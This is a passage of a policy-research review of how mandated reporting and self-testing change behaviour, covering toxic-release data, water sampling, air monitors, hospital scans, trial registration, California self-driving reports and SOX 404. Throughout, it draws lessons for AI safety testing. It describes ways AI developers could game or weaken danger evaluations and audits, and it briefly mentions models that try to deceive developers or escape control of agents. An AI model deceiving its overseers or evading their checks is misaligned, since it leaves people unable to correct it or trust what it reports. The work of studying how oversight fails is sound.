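The Toxics Release Inventory is the main American example cited of managers learning from figures the law required them to compile. Under the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, manufacturers must estimate and report each year how much of each listed chemical they release to air, water and land. The first reports were due on July 1, 1988, according to the EPA.

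Officials called the first national totals "startling" when they came out in April 1989 (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1989). About 17,500 facilities had reported 22.5 billion pounds of toxic chemicals, and officials thought the true total was higher. Their reaction is good evidence that the government had not known the scale of the releases, but it doesn't show that the people running the plants were surprised.

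The best evidence from the time about companies concerns the work of compiling the figures. The Los Angeles Times (1988) quoted an official of a manufacturers' association who knew of a company with an "excellent environmental compliance record" that had spent $1 million on its reports for 40 plants. That is $25,000 per plant, so even this well-run company probably didn't already have the totals. The official also thought that thousands of companies, perhaps 10,000, had missed the deadline, and that many smaller ones didn't know the law covered them.

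This is weak evidence that reporting led managers to discover a problem. The company is unnamed, and the official was arguing that the government had underestimated the cost of the law, so she had a reason to choose an expensive example. She described what the company spent to find the figures, but not what its managers thought of them or whether they changed anything in response. An internal memo in which a manager reacted to an unexpected total and ordered a change would be much stronger evidence.

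Before the data were first published, the journalist Cristine Russell described government and industry as "increasingly nervous" about how the public would use them, and both had started campaigns to influence the debate. A manager who cut releases at that time might have been shocked by the total, worried about press coverage, or both.

Reported releases fell over the following years, including by about 38 percent in Illinois between 1988 and 1997. But the state's EPA attributed a large fall in cancer-causing air emissions to compliance with regulations as well as to voluntary action, sometimes in response to local citizens. The federal EPA also ran a voluntary programme, 33/50, from 1991 to 1995, which, according to Sam (2009), targeted 17 of the more than 650 chemicals in the inventory.

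Researchers can't easily separate the inventory's effect from these other influences, because there were no comparable national figures before the law took effect. Even the first two years are hard to compare, since the number of reporting facilities rose to 19,762 in the second, according to the EPA's *1988 Toxic Release Inventory National Report Available*. Later declines could also partly reflect changes in how plants estimated their releases. The next section examines the accuracy of the figures.

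The first AI transparency reports have a similar problem. If developers start publishing the number of test runs only because a law requires it, nobody outside the companies will know how many they ran before. A rise in that number after the first year might reflect better testing, but outsiders still couldn't tell what changed when the law took effect.

### Laws that require pollution-prevention plans

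The state planning laws that Bennear studied are the closest test of whether compulsory planning itself reveals opportunities. Plants under these laws reduced their toxic releases by more than other plants did and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source.

Manufacturers in every state had to report to the national inventory, so that duty can't by itself explain why plants in the planning states did better. The source reduction finding is also what one would expect if planning worked. A plant can reduce its releases by treating waste at the end of the process, but to produce less waste, it usually has to examine the process and find something to change. In Massachusetts, the plans were confidential, so readers' reactions to them can't have been the cause there.

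However, states chose whether to adopt these laws, and those that did may have been stricter about pollution in other ways. Their plants may also have had more help from officials or more pressure from local residents. These factors could explain part of any difference between the two groups of states.

Plants also reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that better monitoring by regulators could either raise or lower reported releases, depending on how well regulators can verify them. Bennear's comparison would understate the benefit of planning if careful reviews led plants to report releases they had previously missed (surveillance bias), and overstate it if plants under closer scrutiny tended to choose lower estimates.

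Pollution is also easier to plan for than catastrophic AI risk. Plants release chemicals every year, can often measure the effect of a change within months, and may save money by wasting less. Rare accidents are a closer comparison. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes planning duties for these too, including those under Responsible Care, an industry programme in which chemical plant managers assess possible accidents and write emergency plans. But serious accidents are too rare to judge a plant's planning by counting them.

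### Outside pressure, learning and relabelling

If a company already had a figure before the law, being made to collect it can't explain any later improvement. The table therefore shows what each study measured, where the data came from, and whether companies already had the data.

| Law | Outcome | Source of the figures | Did companies already have them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine records in financial reports | Citations and serious injuries | Inspectors for citations; mine operators for injuries | Yes |
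| Water reports for customers | Health violations | Suppliers' monitoring, passed on by states | Yes |
| American greenhouse-gas reporting | Emissions | Facilities | Mostly not, and rivals' detailed figures were also new |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Toxic releases | Plants | Probably often not |
| Pollution-prevention plans | Toxic releases and changes at source | Plants | Releases yes, but not necessarily ways to reduce them |

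Outside pressure, or at least the expectation of it, is the simplest explanation for the mining and water results, because companies improved after publishing facts they already had. Customers and investors needn't do much, since a manager may fix a problem because she expects criticism that never comes. A researcher who looks only for protests or lost sales would miss that pressure. Senior managers may also learn of a problem for the first time from a public report, even if their staff have known about it for years.

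The best evidence for learning comes from the planning laws and from Tomar's work on benchmarking. Of the two, only benchmarking depends on publication. Confidential summaries, like those California receives on internal use, might therefore lead a developer to review its own testing, but they can't help it learn from another company's.

Companies might have relabelled harm to make their records look better without reducing it. The serious injuries in the mining study are the best evidence against this as a general explanation, since a mine can't easily reclassify a death or a permanent disability. Companies can more easily influence figures for water violations and toxic releases through sampling or estimation. For greenhouse gases, Tomar found similar results when he estimated emissions from separate data on carbon monoxide. Misreporting could explain this only if companies misreported both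 greenhouse gases and carbon monoxide, which is possible but less likely.

Even if none of the improvement came from relabelling, these studies would not show whether companies assess their dangers better. They measure injuries, violations and emissions, which can fall because a company acts on an old test result. A before-and-after study of testing would need to count the water samples a supplier failed to take or the serious hazards a plant's review missed. For an AI developer, it would need the number of test runs, the elicitation methods and the dangers left untested, before and after the reporting duty began.

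## Studies of how testing changes when its results are published

Researchers can see how testers respond to publication when they can compare the published results with another record, such as a log of every sample or satellite data for the same place. Studies of water, air, hospitals, medical trials and self-driving cars suggest that testers may change how much they test, when and where they test, what they record and what they claim to have found. In most of these cases a bad result could also bring a penalty, so researchers can't fully separate the effects of publication and enforcement.

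### Extra water samples

American water suppliers regularly test for coliforms, a group of bacteria that can indicate contamination. Until 2016, a supplier that took at least 40 samples a month broke the federal limit if more than 5 percent of them contained coliforms. The rule set a minimum number of samples but let suppliers take more.

A supplier that finds coliforms in 3 of 40 samples has a rate of 7.5 percent, which is a violation. If it takes another 20 samples and all are clean, the rate falls to 3 in 60, or exactly 5 percent, and the supplier has complied. Even if each additional sample has a 2 percent chance of containing coliforms, the chance that all 20 are clean is 0.98^20, or about 67 percent. The supplier can improve those odds by sampling where it expects clean water.

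Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead (2009), in *Sampling out*, looked for this behaviour in monthly data from more than 500 Massachusetts water systems between 1993 and 2003. The systems that could most easily avoid a violation by taking extra samples were the most likely to take them. Without the extra samples, there would have been significantly more violations. Some suppliers may have been trying to find the source of the contamination, which is good practice, but they would have had that reason whether or not extra samples could prevent a violation. Dilution could therefore explain some of the fall in violations that Bennear and Olmstead linked to mailed water reports in the same state over largely the same years.

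This kind of extra testing would be hard to detect in an AI report. A developer that treats a success rate above 5 percent as dangerous could respond to 3 successes in 40 attempts by adding 20 attempts at a harder version of the task. Readers would see a larger sample, which is normally a sign of a better test. They would need the original plan or a chronological log of the runs to see why the developer added the attempts.

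According to the State of Oregon's *EPA Revised Total Coliform Rule*, the limit for water suppliers now applies to *E. coli*, a more reliable sign of faecal contamination. A supplier with a confirmed *E. coli* result exceeds the limit even if all its other samples are clean. It also exceeds the limit if it doesn't take the required repeat samples or doesn't check a coliform-positive sample for *E. coli*, so it gains nothing by skipping these follow-up tests.

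### Cleaner air on monitored days

Many American air monitors take a reading only once every six days, on a schedule that companies and cities can know in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to show that air quality was significantly worse on the other five days. Weekly work patterns can't easily explain the difference, because each reading falls on a different day of the week from the last.

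Zou attributes the gap to polluters cutting back briefly on monitored days, especially when high pollution put a city at risk of breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions. The American Economic Association, which published the study, notes that the counties with the largest gaps tended to have wood product manufacturing and mining. This suggests that those industries may have been responsible, but a correlation across counties can't identify individual plants.

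The monitors could be accurate and still give a misleading average, and checking their calibration wouldn't reveal the problem. As an exaggerated example, if pollution were 10 units on five unmonitored days and 7 on the one monitored day, the official average would be 7 and the true average 9.5.

An agency that runs its own monitors can also switch them off when it expects bad air. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether monitor shutdowns coincided with air quality alerts, which local governments issue based on their own pollution forecasts. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. This suggests that the practice isn't the norm, although the method would miss an agency that shut down its monitor without issuing an alert. Mu and colleagues discuss using satellite measurements and statistical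 estimates of the missing readings to deter such shutdowns.

AI developers can similarly choose which version of a model they test and whether its safeguards are on. Outsiders can test a released model at times the developer doesn't choose, much as a satellite can measure air without the plant's cooperation. To test a model that the company uses only internally, they would need the company's permission.

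### Toxic emissions on paper and in the air

*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants report to the Toxics Release Inventory with concentrations measured by Environmental Protection Agency monitors. Plants reported large drops in emissions, but the monitors didn't always show similar drops.

The mismatch between the plants' reports and the monitor readings is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove that plants misreported. Monitors also pick up pollution from traffic, businesses outside the inventory and sources upwind, so a plant could halve its emissions and barely change the reading.

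De Marchi and Hamilton therefore also looked at the digits in the reports. Many sets of figures that span a wide range follow Benford's law, under which the first digit is *d* with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*). About 30 percent of the figures start with 1 and fewer than 5 percent with 9. People who invent numbers tend to use the digits more evenly. If the measured concentrations of a chemical follow Benford's law, honest reports of its emissions should too. Rounding and shared estimation formulas can also disturb the digits, so a departure from the law is a reason to check the data but doesn't show what went wrong.

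Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, built on this approach and found that plants' figures for lead had become more accurate over time, a result they call "a puzzle" in the title. If accuracy improves while emissions are changing, a reader who sees only the reported totals can't tell how much of the change in them comes from each. The same problem would affect AI reports if developers became better at recording incidents while their models were changing.

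### Hospitals that scanned more and looked worse

Some patients develop blood clots in their veins after surgery, and a clot that reaches the lungs can kill. Many clots cause no obvious symptoms, so a hospital's recorded rate depends partly on how often its doctors order scans. American public reporting programmes nevertheless used the rate to measure hospital quality.

*Evaluation of surveillance bias* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) compared hospitals' clot rates with their use of scans and with other measures of quality. HealthDay reports that the clot and scan rates came from Medicare claims for 954,926 surgical patients discharged from 2,786 hospitals. Hospitals with higher quality scores did more to prevent clots but had higher clot rates, even after adjusting for patients' risks. Hospitals that used scans more also had higher clot rates. The researchers described this surveillance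 bias as "the more you look, the more you find" (Healio, 2013).

Differences in detection rates can reverse a ranking. Suppose two hospitals each operate on 1,000 patients. One has 20 patients with clots and finds 80 percent of them, so it reports 16. The other has 30 and finds 40 percent, so it reports 12 and looks safer despite having more patients with clots.

An alternative explanation is that hospitals with sicker patients have more clots and also order more scans. Critics questioned whether billing data recorded patients' risks well enough to rule this out, so *Association between Hospital Imaging Use and Venous Thromboembolism Events Rates* (Ju, Chung and colleagues, 2014) reexamined the question with clinical data. *Postoperative Venous Thromboembolism Outcomes Measure* (Chung, Ju and colleagues, 2015) stated that several studies had demonstrated the bias and examined how many hospitals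 the measure put in the wrong category.

Any law that makes public the number of dangers a tester found will reward weaker testing if customers or officials treat a lower number as safer. Suppose two AI models each have ten dangerous abilities, and each ability shows up in 5 percent of attempts. A developer that tests for each ability ten times will find about four of them, while one that tests for each a hundred times will probably find all ten.

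Incident counts also depend on how hard a developer looks for incidents. A developer that reports no loss of control over its agents during testing may have good safeguards, or it may not have watched the agents closely enough to notice. In some circumstances, SB 53 requires companies to report a model's attempts to deceive them, but they can report only the attempts they detect.

Publishing the amount of testing effort beside the number of dangerous abilities found helps readers interpret that number. Two teams working separately can also estimate how many abilities both have missed. If one team finds eight and the other finds six, with four in common, the second team has found half of what the first did. If it also found half of all the abilities, its six imply a total of about 12. The teams have found ten between them, so about two remain. This assumes that the teams work independently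 and that all the abilities are equally easy to find. In practice both teams would tend to miss the hardest ones, so the estimate would usually be too low.

### Heart trials before and after registration

The most favourable evidence comes from medical trials, where publication rules changed what researchers had to commit to before reporting their results. A trial may measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and many other outcomes. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, a useless treatment has a 2.5 percent chance of appearing beneficial on any one of them. With ten independent outcomes, the chance of at least one such false benefit is 1 − 0.975^10, or about 22 percent. Researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the data can pick the one that appears to benefit and report it as a success.

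A 1997 American law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers must declare their main outcome. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI).

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
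|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |
| Paper named a main outcome | 23 | 25 |
| Paper had a diagram accounting for participants | 5 | 14 |

The drop in reported benefits is too large to be plausibly explained by chance (p = 0.0005). The best evidence that registration contributed to it is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than their main one. If researchers had been free to present those results as the main finding, 12 to 14 trials might have claimed success, depending on whether the 12 include the two that succeeded on their main outcome. Fourteen would be 56 percent of the later trials, almost the same share as before 2000.

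Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the change, because ordinary heart care had also improved, which leaves less room for any added treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved in designing and running the trials. They considered two other explanations less likely. Later trials weren't comparing treatments with stronger alternatives, since 60 percent of the earlier trials and 64 percent of the later ones used a placebo. A shortage of promising new drugs also seemed unlikely, because nearly all the trials tested treatments that researchers had already studied.

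Their list of trials gives two further reasons for caution. None of the 55 came out between 1997 and 1999, so the data can't show whether results changed suddenly when registration began. And 12 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 1997, so the researchers registered them before publishing the results but can't have done so before starting the trials.

On a rough sorting of the list, 7 of the 14 earlier trials that counted deaths, heart attacks or similar events showed a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones. The drop therefore isn't explained by later trials counting such events more often, even though preventing them is harder than changing blood pressure or artery width.

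Registration probably made the claims more honest, but it isn't clear by how much. The study also doesn't show that researchers measured patients' health any better. In AI testing, developers are tempted to select a reassuring result rather than an impressive one. A developer could try five versions of a cyberattack test and present the one its model failed as the main result. Declaring the main test beforehand would make that harder.

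### California's self-driving reports

From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report each year how far they had driven and how often the cars "disengaged". The California State Assembly background paper *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines a disengagement as the self-driving mode shutting down because of a detected failure, or the test driver having to take immediate control for safety.

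In February 2026, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published what may be the last of these yearly reports, covering more than 9 million test miles. *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) states that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports left out simulations, testing on private roads or in other states, and cars operating commercially under a deployment permit.

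People drew conclusions from the figures anyway. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog, in *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, cited 124 failures in 635,868 miles by Google's Waymo, about one every 5,100 miles, as evidence that the cars weren't ready. Waymo (2019) presented an improvement to one every 11,017 miles as a sign of progress. According to the law firm Fenwick, Waymo later said that the metric "does not provide relevant insights". Its rate had improved again by then, so it wasn't simply objecting to a poor result.

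The companies didn't all count the same events. Jalopnik's *California's Autonomous Car Reports Are The Best In The Country* describes how Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, listed only disengagements during "planned tests". Nissan left out disengagements at the start or end of a drive. Tesla reported no autonomous test miles because it gathered data from customers' cars during normal driving. An unnamed source told Jalopnik that a Cruise car had commonly needed four or five safety-related disengagements every couple of hours. This is one person's account, but the official figures couldn't confirm or refute it because each company chose what to include.

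Disengagement totals also combined important events with unimportant ones, as Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) pointed out. Cruise's co-founder Kyle Vogt wrote in January 2020 that its drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other road users or out of caution. A company that wanted a lower figure therefore had a reason to tell its drivers to wait longer before intervening, which could make testing more dangerous.

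Vogt also claimed that the metric was leading companies to test and demonstrate their cars in easier places, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. Suppose a car disengages once per 1,000 miles downtown and 0.1 times per 1,000 miles in the suburbs. A company that splits its driving equally between the two will report 0.55 disengagements per 1,000 miles. If it moves to 90 percent suburban driving, the rate falls to 0.19 with no change to the software.

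The incentive is real, but Vogt's claim is weak evidence that companies responded to it. Cruise tested mainly in San Francisco, so it stood to gain if readers discounted its rivals' easier miles. Its choice of city also shows that a company could have stronger reasons to test somewhere difficult, such as planning to operate there. GM Authority (2020) reported that even Vogt thought the data were good for giving the public a sense of what was happening. According to Claims Journal (2020), he also wanted companies and regulators to review large amounts of raw video.

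### What California now requires instead

The DMV dropped disengagement reports in new rules adopted on April 28, 2026. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, it accepted the industry's argument that many disengagements were discretionary or routine. Companies testing with a driver must now report each time the driver takes over because of a system failure. For driverless cars, they must report each time one stops in a traffic lane and needs a person to move it. Disengagement reports, for years the state's main safety figure, had not captured these stoppages. The California State Assembly paper says that the DMV had previously known of them only from social media and news reports.

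Companies must also report hard braking during tests. The rule covers braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, if it slows the car by at least 3 metres per second on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. The car's instruments can measure this, so the company has little say in what counts. However, the 35 mph threshold excludes many city streets. The DMV also dropped a proposal to make companies explain the cause of each event after the companies objected to the work involved.

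Reports of system failures leave more room for judgement. A company no longer has to count courtesy takeovers, but it decides whether a driver took over because of a malfunction or out of caution. The DMV can ask for more information about particular incidents, which gives it some way to check these decisions. The rules haven't been in force long enough to tell whether companies will interpret "system failure" consistently.

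Other changes make the figures easier to compare. Companies must file monthly reports of miles driven and system failures on standard templates that define each entry and its units. They must also say when they have nothing to report, so officials can distinguish that from a failure to file. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the DMV's announcement, also describes minimum test distances, such as 50,000 miles for light vehicles at each phase. Makers of heavy trucks can count some miles from other states, but only if the roads, speeds, weather and traffic are comparable to those where they want to operate, which limits the benefit of choosing easy routes.

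Applicants for a driverless permit must also describe a safety case. The DMV asks them to explain how the evidence supports the case but doesn't require all the evidence, and it may have outside experts review the case. This comes closer to judging a company's reasoning than a yearly count did.

### Limiting the tester's choices

In the cases that went wrong, testers could make a choice that improved the published figure without improving the product or the test. Regulators can remove some of these choices and make others visible.

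| Choice that can distort the figure | Rule that would limit it | What an AI developer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Adding samples after a bad result | Fix the number in advance and report extra samples separately | State how many runs it planned and how many it made |
| Behaving differently when measured | Measure continuously or without warning | Allow checks on the model in use at times it doesn't choose |
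| Looking less hard for problems | Publish effort beside results | Give the runs, tools and elicitation methods behind each result |
| Selecting the best outcome afterwards | Register the main outcome first | File its tasks and danger thresholds before the first run |
| Counting only some events | Use one definition and one template | Use the same definition of an incident as its competitors |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds at which they would treat a model as dangerous, but a company can still wait until it has seen some results to settle its tasks and number of runs. It could file a more detailed plan under seal with a state office and release it with the model, which would fix the test questions in advance while keeping them secret. Testers would still need freedom to investigate unexpected results. Medical researchers have that freedom and can publish unplanned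 findings as long as readers can tell which outcome was originally planned.

Uniform test protocols work well for quantities such as braking force, which mean the same thing from year to year. But a fixed cyberattack task may be too easy for a new model or may have appeared in its training data. Instead, requiring developers to describe their tests in the same terms lets them update the tasks while readers can still see how thoroughly each company tested.

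Companies can easily inflate their testing effort once they have to publish it. A developer could report 500 hours of elicitation by inexperienced staff, or run a task that the model easily fails a thousand times, much as water suppliers took extra samples. Someone with access to the logs would need to judge whether the testing could have found anything.

That person also needs to have no other business with the developer. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper, describes Chinese cities that gave other contracts to the outside firms assigned to run their air monitors. Measured pollution dropped around the time the contracts were signed. If the readings improved but the air didn't, assigning an outside monitor wasn't enough, because the city could still offer the firm other work. A rule that covers only the fee for an AI audit would likewise let the developer offer the auditor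 other work.

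## Evidence from company accounts and internal controls

Researchers can rarely find out what a company's safety tests missed. Missed problems are easier to study in financial reporting. American public companies must assess their own controls over financial reporting and publish the result. Some later have to correct their accounts, and researchers can then check whether those companies had reported that their controls were effective.

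A financial control is a routine that prevents or catches errors in the accounts. A company might require one employee to approve each invoice and another to pay it. To test that control, someone could pick 25 payments and look for both signatures. Accountants call a flaw in a control a material weakness if it could let a major error in the accounts go unnoticed.

### What section 404 requires

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, explains the two main duties in section 404. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess the company's controls as of the end of its financial year and publish their conclusion in the annual report. They cannot call the controls effective if there is even one material weakness. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to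 test the controls as well and publish an opinion.

Every public company must publish the managers' assessment, but many don't need the auditor's opinion. The exemption covers companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares, and those with up to $700 million if their yearly revenue is below $100 million. "Emerging growth" companies, with revenue below $1.235 billion, are exempt for up to five years.

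Section 404 therefore combines a duty to disclose with a duty to test, the combination that the economic models support. It also gives companies a reason to test early, because a weakness that staff find in March and fix by December doesn't count against the company in the year-end assessment. California's SB 53 is closer to section 404(a) alone, and Illinois will add something like section 404(b) in 2028.

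### How often companies gave a warning

A company that discovers a major error in its published accounts issues a corrected version, called a restatement. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies whose restatements they could trace to weak controls, and read the control reports those companies had issued with the original accounts.

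Rice and Weber studied companies that had restated their accounts to correct errors linked to weak internal controls. Only 32.4 percent had reported a material weakness at the time of the errors, and that share fell over the years studied. The rest, and their auditors, had said the controls were effective. A fall in the number of reported weaknesses therefore doesn't show that controls have improved.

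Later work gives similar figures. *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) examined 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and 2010. GAO cites a 2023 study of restatements and a 2017 study of accounting fraud.

| Companies | Share with a warning beforehand |
|---|---|
| Restatements linked to weak controls (Rice and Weber) | 32.4% |
| All restatements, 2004 to 2010 (Rice, Weber and Wu) | 134 of 659 (20%) |
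| The same, leaving out companies that never admitted a weakness | 134 of 448 (30%) |
| Restatements (2023 study), auditors' opinions only | 34% |
| Fraud cases (2017 study), auditors' opinions only | 36 of 127 (28%) |

These figures probably make section 404 look worse than it is, because a company that finds a weakness and repairs it may never need to restate its accounts. Suppose that 100 companies have a material weakness. Sixty report it and start repairs, and 10 of those still have to restate. Of the 40 that report nothing, 20 restate. A researcher who studied only the 30 companies that restated would find that a third had reported their weakness, although 60 percent of all 100 had. Rice and Weber caution that their results may not apply to weaknesses that never lead to a restatement. Companies also find it easier to recognise a weakness once they know about the error it allowed.

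Even so, hindsight alone does not easily explain which companies gave a warning. Companies were less likely to report an existing weakness if they needed to raise money from outside, were larger, used one of the biggest audit firms, or paid their auditors more for services other than the audit. The last finding supports the earlier concern that an AI developer could influence its auditor by offering it other work. Companies were more likely to report a weakness if they had recently changed their auditor or their managers, or if the auditor had put in more effort. The link with effort could arise because auditors who work harder find more weaknesses, or because auditors work harder where they expect trouble.

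An adverse opinion on a company's internal controls is more informative than a clean one. Carcello (2012), an accounting professor who testified to Congress in favour of auditors' control opinions, cited research on accruals, the estimates in a company's accounts of money earned or owed but not yet paid. Companies that reported material weaknesses in their controls had less reliable accruals. Accruals became more reliable at companies that fixed the weaknesses, but not at the others. He also cited research showing that chief financial officers were more likely to leave after an adverse opinion, and that companies tended to replace them with better-qualified people. Publishing the opinion may therefore improve controls partly by changing who is responsible for them.

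### The cost of having given a warning

Rice, Weber and Wu compared what happened to the 134 companies that had reported a weakness and the 525 that hadn't after their restatements. If the law penalized companies for not reporting weaknesses, those that hadn't reported one should have fared worse. They did no worse on any of four outcomes and usually did better, according to *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, a release from the study's publisher, the American Accounting Association. Companies that had reported a weakness were about 6 percent more likely to face action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and 5 to 10 percent more likely to face a class action. They were also 15 to 26 percent more likely to replace a top manager and 6 to 9 percent more likely to change auditor.

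The researchers adjusted for the size and length of the misstatement and the fall in the share price. They found the same pattern among companies that seemed to have misstated their accounts on purpose. They suggest that a manager who has reported a weakness can't plausibly claim later that they didn't know about it.

The claim in the release's subtitle that the law "penalizes" transparency is stronger than the evidence supports. Rice and Weber had already found that companies in poor financial health, or with a history of control problems, were more likely to report a weakness. Shareholders might have sued such companies, or boards might have dismissed their managers, even if the companies had reported no weakness. The comparison also leaves out the companies that gained most from reporting a weakness, those that fixed it and never had to restate their accounts. The evidence is firmer that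 regulators and courts didn't single out companies that had wrongly certified their controls.

SB 53's good-faith exception could create a similar problem, because a developer that publishes a worrying result can't later claim it didn't know of the danger. The attorney general would also find it easier to use a company's own admission against it than to prove that a reassuring report was unreasonable.

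### Who finds the flaws and who grades them

In *Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies*, Bedard and Graham (2011) used audit firms' records to determine who had found each internal control flaw. Their data covered companies with revenue of $1 billion or less in 2004 and 2005, when the Section 404 rules were new. Carcello reports that auditors, rather than the companies' staff, found about 75 percent of the flaws that the companies hadn't yet fixed. Bentley University, Bedard and Graham's institution, puts the figure at 72 percent in *The Value of Auditor Testing of Internal Controls*.

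The study's figure covers only unrepaired flaws, so it leaves out those that staff found and repaired. Suppose staff find 60 flaws and repair 50 of them before the end of the year, and auditors then find 30 more. Auditors have found 30 of the 40 unrepaired flaws, or 75 percent, even though staff found two-thirds of the total. The study is good evidence that auditors find many flaws that staff miss, but it doesn't show that staff are poor testers.

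Staff missed these flaws even though they knew that auditors would soon run their own tests. This fits poorly with the theory that people test more carefully when they expect experts to check their work. Some staff may even have tested less because they expected the auditors to catch what they missed. An AI developer could likewise leave difficult tests to an outside evaluator who has only a few weeks with the model.

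Managers also tended to grade the flaws they found as less severe than the auditors did, and auditors frequently overrode them. The grade determines what the public learns, because only a material weakness, the most severe grade, leads to an adverse opinion. Bedard and Graham found that many companies with clean opinions had numerous lesser flaws. An AI developer makes a similar judgement when it decides whether a test result has crossed its danger threshold.

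The most direct evidence that section 404 improved companies' internal controls comes from the people who did the work. *Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Work* surveyed 171 heads and managers of internal audit and identified improvements in controls that followed directly from the evaluations. These respondents could see changes that outsiders could not, but they also had an interest in showing that their department's expensive work had been worthwhile.

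### Companies without an auditor's opinion

The exemptions let researchers study how reliable a company's own assessment is when no auditor checks it. *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimated that exempt companies wrongly reported effective controls at a rate of 9.3 percent, compared with 5.8 percent if auditors had given opinions, according to Mondaq's *Section 404(b) Auditor Attestation*. By this estimate, auditors would have prevented a little over a third of the misreporting.

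Ge and colleagues then compared the costs and benefits of the exemption from 2007 to 2014. Exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees. Companies that misreported their controls, and so didn't repair them, lost an estimated $719 million in operating performance. Share prices also took longer to reflect the weaknesses, a delay the researchers valued at $935 million. The $935 million is a weaker argument against the exemption, because investors who sold at the inflated prices gained what the buyers lost. The $719 million alone exceeds the savings, but some of these companies may have performed poorly because they were badly run in other ways.

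Requiring managers to assess their own controls still seems to have some benefit. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* compared companies worth less than $150 million that had only recently been required to publish a management assessment with others of that size that had long been subject to the full rules. The risk of major errors in the accounts fell significantly more in the first group, as did two statistical signs that managers were adjusting profits through their accounting choices. The requirement took effect for the first group in late 2007, just before the financial crisis, which may have affected the two groups differently. The results also concern the accuracy of accounts, so they are only indirect evidence that managers tested their controls better.

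The share of adverse assessments doesn't show whether managers or auditors assess internal controls more strictly. Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* reports that 23.7 percent of management reports for 2021 were adverse, compared with 5.8 percent of auditors' assessments. The gap may arise because the companies that file only a management report are mostly small, and many lack trained accountants. Restatement rates are no better as a measure, because a careful auditor lowers the rate by preventing some errors and raises it by uncovering others. In SEC figures that GAO cites for 2014 to 2016, the yearly rate of major restatements was 2.5 percent for small exempt companies and 2.7 percent for medium-sized companies with an auditor's opinion.

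In May 2026 the SEC proposed changes that would exempt about 81 percent of reporting companies from the auditor's opinion, though these companies account for only about 6.5 percent of the value of publicly held shares, according to Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*. The law professor George Georgiev (2026) objects that Congress meant relief for young companies to be temporary, while the proposal would make it the default. Supporters point to the expense, and GAO found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year a company lost its exemption. A&O Shearman expects final versions of some of the SEC's proposals in early 2027 (*The SEC's Public Company Agenda*, 2026).

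### Whether accounting rules teach managers anything

Studies of section 404 compare a company's published assessment of its internal controls with later events. Two other studies test more directly whether complying with a reporting rule gives managers new information.

Cheng, Cho and Yang (2018), in *Financial Reporting Changes and the Internal Information Environment*, studied a 2001 change in how American companies account for goodwill. If a company pays $100 million for a business whose separate assets are worth $70 million after subtracting debts, it records the other $30 million as goodwill. Companies used to write this off in regular instalments, which needed no new information. The new standard, SFAS 142, ended the instalments and made companies test at least once a year whether goodwill had lost value. To do that, managers generally had to estimate what each part of the business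 was worth, often by forecasting its cash flow.

Cheng and colleagues couldn't observe what managers knew, so they measured how accurately managers forecast their own company's profits. Managers with better information should make smaller errors. The researchers found that forecasts became more accurate at companies affected by the standard, relative to those at other companies, which suggests that managers had learned something useful from the yearly test.

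The evidence on managers' forecasts is probably the accounting evidence closest to the question about AI testing, because it concerns what people inside the company know. But forecasts are voluntary, so average accuracy would improve if managers who felt unsure stopped making them. Managers can also hit a forecast by adjusting the accounts. And the Sarbanes-Oxley Act introduced new duties at nearly the same time, which may have affected companies with many acquisitions more than others.

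*Corporate Investment and Changes in GAAP* (Shroff, 2017) uses changes in companies' investment as a sign that managers learned something from new American accounting rules (GAAP). A new rule about how to record a cost doesn't change the cost, so managers who already knew the figure have little reason to change their plans. In 1990, for example, a new standard made companies estimate the future cost of their retirees' healthcare, which most had recorded only when they paid the bills. A manager who saw the total for the first time might well cut other spending.

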